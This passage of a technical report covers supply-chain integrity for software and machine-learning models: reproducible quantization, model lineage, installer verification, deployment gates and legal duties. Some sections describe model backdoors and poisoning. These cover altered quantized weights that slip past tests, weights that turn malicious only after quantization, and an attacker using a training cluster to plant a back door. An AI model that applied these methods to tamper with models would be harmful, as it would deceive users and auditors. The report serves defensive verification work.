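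Special hardware can reduce that dependence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, so even the machine's owner should be unable to falsify it. Cesarano and Monperrus consider this promising but wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. This approach also moves trust to the chip maker. Liu and Tsai point out, in the case of quantization, that the statement proves only that an approved program ran, so the program itself could still be incorrect.

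### Inputs that nobody declared

The one fault that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate did not catch was an unlisted input. To find out how often that happens, they studied public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that divides a machine-learning pipeline into stages such as preparing data, training and evaluation. Developers list each stage's inputs in a file. DVC then reruns only the stages whose listed inputs have changed and reuses the old results for the rest.

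Researchers replayed 38,083 commits from 714 projects and compared the files that developers had listed for each DVC stage with the files that the stage's code imports or names. Of the 3,969 stages that start from a Python file, 54% relied on local code that the developers had not listed. Usually this did no harm, because the unlisted file had not changed. But in 3.3% of commits, DVC would have reused a result even though the code or settings behind it had changed, and this happened at least once in 31% of the projects. Evaluation stages, which produce the numbers that people cite about a model, were the worst affected.

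Not all of these changes altered a result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 cases by hand and found a real unlisted input in 36. In 14 of those, the input had plausibly changed the output. They also tried to rerun 40 cases but got a clean comparison in only three, mostly because files or packages were missing or the code failed. The output had changed in one of the three.

The clearest case is from the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which publishes the program that estimates home values for tax. In January 2024 a developer changed one line in the script that measures how fair the valuations are. The script was not among the listed inputs, so DVC would have kept the old fairness figures. The office added its scripts to the lists that August, and the replay found no more such cases in the 141 commits after that.

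A program can fill in most of the dependency lists. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla added every imported file automatically, the share of commits with an outdated result fell from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of stages that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. They studied public projects, which are probably less careful than a company's production pipeline, and they do not treat these projects as a sample of production pipelines. A signature on a dependency list proves who wrote it but does not prove that the list is complete.

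### From the signed weights to the file that people run

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it fits on smaller computers. Many people run quantized models with llama.cpp, a program that uses the GGUF file format. The weights are grouped into small blocks, and each block stores its weights as small whole numbers along with a scale to multiply them by. With a scale of 0.02, the number 7 stands for 0.14. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. It often also uses a calibration file, which is made by running the model on sample text and records which weights matter most.

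The person who quantizes a model is usually not the one who trained it. That person could sign the smaller file, but could also alter the weights before signing it. To show that the file came from the developer's weights, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

Liu and Tsai examined whether outsiders can verify converted models. They took the 200 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face with the most downloads in August 2026, dropped two without a weight file, and checked what the other 198 disclose. For 148 of them (75%), the full-precision weights and any calibration file were available, under a generous rule that accepts weights from the parent model's repository. Nineteen descriptions named the version of llama.cpp. None of the repositories recorded the compiler, the processor type or the compiler settings, so by the study's standard outsiders could verify none of the 198.

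The result is zero partly because GGUF has no field for this information, and a file may still be reproducible without that record. Liu and Tsai therefore tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four Qwen repositories, all from one publisher who discloses more than most. The table shows how many they rebuilt with every weight identical.

| Information used | On an Intel or AMD processor | On an ARM processor |
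|---|---|---|
| The published description only | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Also the exact precision of each part of the model | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Also a compiler setting that forbids fused arithmetic | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The description gives one label for the whole file, such as Q4_K_M, although the publisher stored some parts more precisely. The file records those choices, but llama.cpp's standard preset does not reproduce them. The compiler setting matters because of the fused multiply-add instruction, which also affects training results. When two scales are nearly equally good, a rounding difference can change which one the program picks, and therefore the weights in the block. The file that matched nowhere came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the processor it runs on.

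In a separate test with another Qwen model, the standard builds for the two kinds of processor produced different files for three of four quantization types. Disabling fused arithmetic made the files match for all four types, and the change in quality was too small to distinguish from zero. Liu and Tsai credit the fix to an earlier proposal to the llama.cpp project, which had not adopted it by September 2026.

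The calibration file was harder to reproduce. A new one made from the same text with the same version of the software matched none of the published file's 186 entries exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but the differences changed 141 of the 335 parts of the quantized model. The publisher therefore has to supply the calibration file.

An attacker can hide changes among these small legitimate differences. A verifier who does not know how the publisher built a file has to tolerate some variation, and in a model with 1.1 billion quantized weights that tolerance allowed about two million altered ones. Stricter statistical tests would not solve the problem. Liu and Tsai made tiny changes to the weights for one word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" without triggering any of their three tests. If legitimate conversions always give identical files,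 a verifier can detect even one altered weight because it changes the digest.

One proposal would have llama.cpp forbid fused arithmetic by default and GGUF files record the software version and build settings. The person who quantizes a model would sign a list giving the digest of the original weights, the precision of each part, the calibration file, the build environment, and the tokenizer and chat template. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish the results in a transparency log, so ordinary users would only have to look them up.

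The evidence comes from CPU conversions of a few model families, mostly from one publisher. Liu and Tsai did not test GPU quantization methods, which may not be repeatable. Their scheme also cannot catch an attack in which somebody prepares full-precision weights that behave normally and turn malicious only after quantization, because a rebuilder would reproduce the malicious file exactly.

### The dispute over model lineage

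Researchers disagree about whether tools built for software packages can record such a chain of conversions. Google (2023) argued on its security blog that developers can and should protect their models with SLSA and Sigstore, treating training as analogous to a build, and Meiklejohn and colleagues built on the same analogy. Cesarano and Monperrus think the analogy fails because in-toto and SLSA describe steps with one parent and a predictable result. A model can have several parents, its training involves chance, and each step may take place in a different organisation.

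Suppose a clinic fine-tunes tinytalk, training it further on a small dataset of its medical notes. A hobbyist then merges the result with a version that someone else tuned for programming, averaging the two sets of weights. Another user quantizes the merged model.

| Step | Inputs to record | Room in existing formats | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | tinytalk, the notes, the script, the settings and the random seed | Yes | Only with reproducible arithmetic and access to the notes |
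| Merging | Both tuned models and the weight given to each | Yes | Yes, with the same software build |
| Quantization | The merged model, the precision of each part, the calibration file and the compiler settings | Yes, but optional | Yes, if the publisher discloses all of them |

SLSA can record a model with several parents because its field for resolved dependencies is a list, and nearly every package build already has more than one input. A hobbyist who derives a model from two others can list both there with their digests. Gan and Ghodsi use in-toto statements for datasets as well as models, and Liu and Tsai found that SLSA also has fields that could hold the calibration file and the build environment. However, no agreed profile makes these entries mandatory for models.

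Cesarano and Monperrus are partly right about randomness. They wrote that trained models cannot be checked by comparing outputs, but OPEN-1B, published five months later, is a counterexample, although an expensive one. The clinic can record its random seed in any format, but on ordinary software the seed will not let anyone repeat the run. They suggest checking the predictable steps by hash and using attestation only for training, which suits the tinytalk chain well. However, they count quantization among the predictable steps, and Liu and Tsai's results show that it is predictable only once the publisher has fixed the compiler setting.

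Their strongest point is that some contributors may be unable or unwilling to disclose their part. The clinic cannot publish its notes and may not want to reveal that it used them. The hobbyist may sign nothing. The last user's record, however complete, then leads back to a merged model of unknown origin. Companies also have reasons to withhold information, such as trade secrets, data licences and fear of lawsuits. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that some production models involve dozens of contributors, and that there is no efficient way to tie attestations about training data to the models derived from that data.

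Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that a signature alone gives users no information about how a model was produced. The package tools can therefore describe tinytalk's lineage only as far as each party is willing to contribute its part.

### True records of poisoned training

A model trained on poisoned data can have a complete and accurate record. If someone plants harmful text on a website and example-lab collects it with its other training data, the record will still correctly list the dataset and its digest, the code and the machines, and every signature will be valid. With OPEN-1B's methods, auditors could replay each step and confirm, bit for bit, that the training used the poisoned text.

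Cesarano and Monperrus describe a worse case, in which an attacker takes over the training cluster and uses it to produce a model with a back door. The cluster signs the record as usual. A clean run elsewhere would give different weights anyway, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering. Exact replay would help if the attacker had used data that the record omits, but not if the poisoned data were part of the declared set. Cesarano and Monperrus cite experiments in which contaminating 0.01% of the training examples was enough to install a back door in a model that learns from pairs of images and text.

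Lineage records are useful when someone finds bad data in a training set. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Its report recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the collection where they could. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could automate this because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it. Lineage records would have given the people responsible a list of models to withdraw, though they would not have kept the images out of the training data.

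## Who checks: installer defaults, deployment policies and legal duties

A signature or provenance record protects users only if some program refuses files that fail the check. PyPI refuses such files when a project uploads them with attestations. PyPI's *pip* (2026), the installer's project page, lists the attestations of version 26.3 as "verified by PyPI on Nov 2, 2026". Pip does not repeat the check when it installs a package, so its users depend on PyPI to have done it properly and to send them the file it checked.

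### What the tools check by default

Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested 25 package managers against an attacker who controls every public server, including the registries, but has no private signing keys. He ran them in containers and routed their traffic through a program that inserted malicious code into the packages. Only Go's package manager and vcpkg (for C and C++) verified every package they downloaded, and only Go's verified signatures by default. Nine others, including uv, caught the tampering if the project had a lock file. Pip, conda and three more needed extra steps even with a lock file.

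| Tool | What it checks by default | What the user can switch on | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip | The digest that the registry sends with the file | Digests from the user's own list | No check during installation |
| uv | Digests in the lock file, where there are any | A rule that every package must have one | No check during installation |
| conda | The digest that the registry sends with the file | Digests from a lock file | Ryan found none to check |
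| Docker | The digests of the image's layers | A fixed image digest | A separate program, such as cosign |
| Kubernetes, which runs containers on many machines | Nothing about the image's origin | An add-on that refuses images | Through the add-on |
| Transformers | Whether the user has allowed code from the model's repository | A fixed commit hash | A separate program, such as OpenSSF's model signing tool |

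Checking a file against a digest from the registry does not protect against a hostile registry, which can send a malicious file with a matching digest. pip's *Secure installs* describes this check as protection against damaged downloads only.

Pip and uv also differ in how they treat lists in which only some packages have digests. Pip rejects them, though since version 26.2 users can switch this rule off with `--no-require-hashes`. By default, uv checks the digests it finds and ignores any that are missing. This matters little for uv's own lock files, which include digests for all files, according to *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (Schütze, 2026). It matters more for a hand-written list, where an attacker could target a package without a digest. Pip also still accepts an MD5 digest in a download address, for compatibility with old projects, although attackers can construct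 two files with the same MD5 digest.

No Python installer checks attestations automatically. When PyPI introduced them, Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) described verification by installers as the missing piece, and two years later it is still missing. The standard lock file, pylock.toml, has a field for the identity that should have published each package, but neither pip nor uv compares it with the attestation, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*. Users have to run a separate program. ONNX, a project that maintains a common format for machine-learning models, gives its users this command, shown here without the full web address:

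```
pypi-attestations verify pypi \
    --repository <onnx/onnx on GitHub> \
    pypi:onnx-1.20.1-cp313-cp313t-win_amd64.whl
```

This check confirms that the wheel came from the onnx/onnx repository. A later `pip install` downloads the wheel again, so the user also needs its digest in a lock file to ensure that pip installs the verified file.

Linux distributions have checked signatures by default for decades, but their task is easier because, as Nesbitt explains, Debian and Fedora sign only packages they have built themselves. If PyPI signed everything it received, it would also have signed the malicious LiteLLM uploads of March 2026.

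Build pipelines are getting better defaults. On 14 October 2026 GitHub released a preview of lock files for GitHub Actions, which also cover the actions that other actions call. They would have protected users who had pinned an old copy of trivy-action but still received the malicious setup-trivy through it. Schütze notes that other tools do not fully support the lock files yet.

### Google's gate for its own programs

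Without waiting for installers to do so, an organisation can check every program before it runs on the organisation's machines, using a written policy that gives the expected source, builder and signer, and block any program that fails.

Google has operated such a gate for more than a decade. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) controls which programs may run on Borg, the system that distributes work across Google's machines. Chaudhuri and colleagues name it among the systems that Google is adapting to protect its AI models. Google's public documentation describes how it works:

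1. The team that owns a service writes a policy for it. A typical policy requires a second engineer to have reviewed the code, and Google's central build system to have built the program from the reviewed version.
2. The build system signs a record of each build.
3. When someone starts the program, BAB compares the record with the policy, and Borg refuses to run the program if they do not match.

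A team can begin in audit mode, in which BAB reports violations but lets the program run. BAB can also keep checking programs after they have started. In an emergency, an engineer can override a refusal, which alerts the service's owners and stays in the logs for review.

Google can cover nearly everything its engineers write with a few rules because it owns the repository, the build system and the machines. A company that installs a hundred packages from PyPI depends on nearly as many repositories and release scripts, and many of those projects publish no provenance records.

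### A policy for a machine-learning service

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant that summarises medical notes. It combines the hospital's own code with PyTorch 2.15.0 and with two invented examples from earlier, the package fastkernels and the model tinytalk. The hospital adopts this policy:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Every Python package | A digest in the lock file, and a release at least three days old |
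| Packages on the "attested" list | Also an attestation from the listed repository and release script |
| The model | Weights in safetensors format, signed by example-lab, with the listed manifest digest |
| The finished container image | Provenance signed by GitHub, showing that the hospital's release script built the image from its main branch |

The ban on other model formats follows a suggestion from CoSAI, which also advises users to check the signer against their policy before they check the files.

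The hospital's release script checks the packages and the model, and stops the build if any of them fails. The Kubernetes add-on then checks the finished image and blocks it from starting if it fails. Without this second check, someone could bypass the release script and put an image straight onto the hospital's servers.

In a release that passes every check, the release script confirms that the fastkernels 0.4.0 wheel matches its digest and that its attestation names example-lab/fastkernels and release.yml. The signature on tinytalk names example-lab, and every file matches the manifest. The script then builds the image, GitHub signs the provenance, and the add-on allows the image to start.

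One night the assistant crashes. An engineer fixes the code, builds a new image on a laptop and signs it with a genuine hospital account. The signature is valid, but the image has no provenance from the release script, so the add-on refuses it. The engineer can merge the fix and let the script build it, or ask a colleague to approve an emergency override. An attacker with the engineer's password would be refused too, unless that account could change the policy, so the hospital has to keep that power away from ordinary accounts. In October, LiteLLM's attacker used one owner's token to turn off the release repository's protections.

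PyTorch 2.15.0 has no attestations, so requiring them for every package would prevent the assistant from starting. The script accepts PyTorch, which is not on the hospital's attested list, based on its digest and age. Fastkernels is on the list because all its earlier releases had attestations. If version 0.4.1 arrives without one, the script rejects it, and the hospital stays on 0.4.0 while someone contacts the project.

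Nesbitt points out that a project can add an attestation to a file on PyPI after the upload, so the record may just be late. If 0.4.1 fixes an urgent vulnerability, the hospital can grant an exception for that wheel's digest, with a responsible person and an end date. An exception for the name "fastkernels" would also admit the next release, which could be malicious.

A policy that required SLSA provenance for Python packages would refuse far more. Even the wheel for pip 26.2.2 has only a publish attestation.

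### One summary for many records

The hospital's add-on could recheck every package inside the image, but it would need all the attestations and the list of expected publishers. SLSA's Verification Summary Attestation avoids this. A trusted checker examines the records once, compares them with a policy and signs the result. The hospital's release script could hand the job to such a checker, which would produce a summary like this, shown in shortened form:

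```
subject:  notes-assistant image, sha256 91be04c7…
predicateType:  SLSA verification summary v1
predicate:
  verifier.id:         hospital package checker
  timeVerified:        1 December 2026, 09:12 UTC
  resourceUri:         hospital registry/notes-assistant
  policy:              notes-assistant policy, sha256 0f7d62aa…
  verificationResult:  PASSED
  verifiedLevels:      SLSA Build Level 2
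```

The add-on then only has to confirm that the hospital's checker signed the summary, that the digest and location match the image it is about to start, and that the result is PASSED at a sufficient level. The policy's digest shows which version of the rules the checker applied. The checker can also use confidential records without passing them on.

SLSA recommends summaries because full verification takes a lot of effort and few organisations can check every record themselves. Collecting the records and finding out which signer to expect for each package probably take more effort than the computing, which took Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate almost no time.

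Relying on summaries makes the hospital depend heavily on the checker, because anyone who steals the checker's signing key can pass any image. Summaries can also become outdated. If the checker had approved an image with LiteLLM 1.107.0 an hour before PyPI quarantined that release, the summary would still have read PASSED the next day. The hospital should set a maximum age for summaries and check running images again when it learns of a new attack.

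### Whether people check

Researchers have studied why people struggle with signatures more closely than how many people verify them. Checking PyPI's attestations requires a separate command, so probably only a tiny share of installations include a check.

One reason is that the benefit is usually invisible. In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) describes being asked four or five times in a month what a signature would add to an encrypted connection and a lock file. He concedes that on an ordinary day a signature adds almost nothing people can see.

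Difficulty is another reason. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA that identified complex implementation and unclear communication as the main obstacles to adoption. Kalu and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners at 13 organisations for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* and found that experts also disagree about the value of signing.

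Ordinary users may not believe the evidence when they see it. When OpenSSF tested designs for showing attestations, it found that participants generally distrusted registry pages. One participant said, "They can put whatever they want on here, can't they?" Some became more confident when the same link to the source code appeared in two places, because they assumed somebody was checking. But if the registry copies both links from one record, the second link adds no evidence.

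False alarms discourage people who do check. Suppose the hospital's attested list has 60 packages that behave like those in Santos-Grueiro's samples. A rule that compared the full signing identity, including the tag or branch, would at some point raise an alarm for about 45 of them. Ignoring the tag or branch would reduce this to about eight. Around six packages would at some point publish a legitimate release without any record. A hospital with a security team could manage those numbers, but a developer working alone would be tempted to switch the rule off.

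### Legal duties

Two governments have considered making suppliers document their software. Only the European Union requires an inventory by law, and neither government now requires all suppliers to provide signed build provenance.

| Text | Signed build provenance | Inventory of components |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Not required | Required from 11 December 2027 |
| US procurement memorandum M-26-05 | Not required | An agency may require one by contract |
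| US Defense Department guidance on AI supply chains, March 2026 | Not binding by itself | Not binding by itself |

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The Act counts an incident as severe if it can lead to malicious code in a product, so a manufacturer whose pipeline published a release like LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have to report it.

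Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, including the duty for manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials in a common machine-readable format. They do not have to publish it, but market surveillance authorities can demand it. It has to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", so a company whose product uses LiteLLM only through another package could comply without listing LiteLLM. Breaches of the Act's essential requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

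Volunteers who publish open-source software without a commercial purpose do not have the duties of manufacturers. The Act creates a category with lighter duties, the "open-source software steward", for organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some incidents, but they cannot be fined.

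The company that builds open-source components into its product bears the main responsibility. It must exercise due diligence over them and report any vulnerability it finds to the component's maintainers. The Act's introductory text suggests ways to exercise due diligence, such as checking that a component receives regular updates and looking it up in vulnerability databases. It does not mention checking signatures, so a company could follow every suggestion and still install a malicious release uploaded the same day.

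The United States has moved from a general requirement to case-by-case decisions. After a May 2021 presidential order on cybersecurity, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-22-18 in September 2022, telling federal agencies to obtain signed statements from software producers that they followed secure development practices. On the standard form, producers confirmed that they maintained provenance for their own code and for third-party components "to the greatest extent feasible", where provenance meant knowing where the code came from. Producers could give their own word without handing over signed build records.

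On 23 January 2026 the Office withdrew that requirement with memorandum M-26-05, which leaves each agency to set its own rules according to risk. Agencies may still use the old form, and their contracts may require suppliers to provide a current bill of materials on request. A supplier's duty therefore depends on the contract it signs. The Defense Department's March 2026 guidance on AI supply chains likewise binds a supplier only if a contract or regulation makes it binding.
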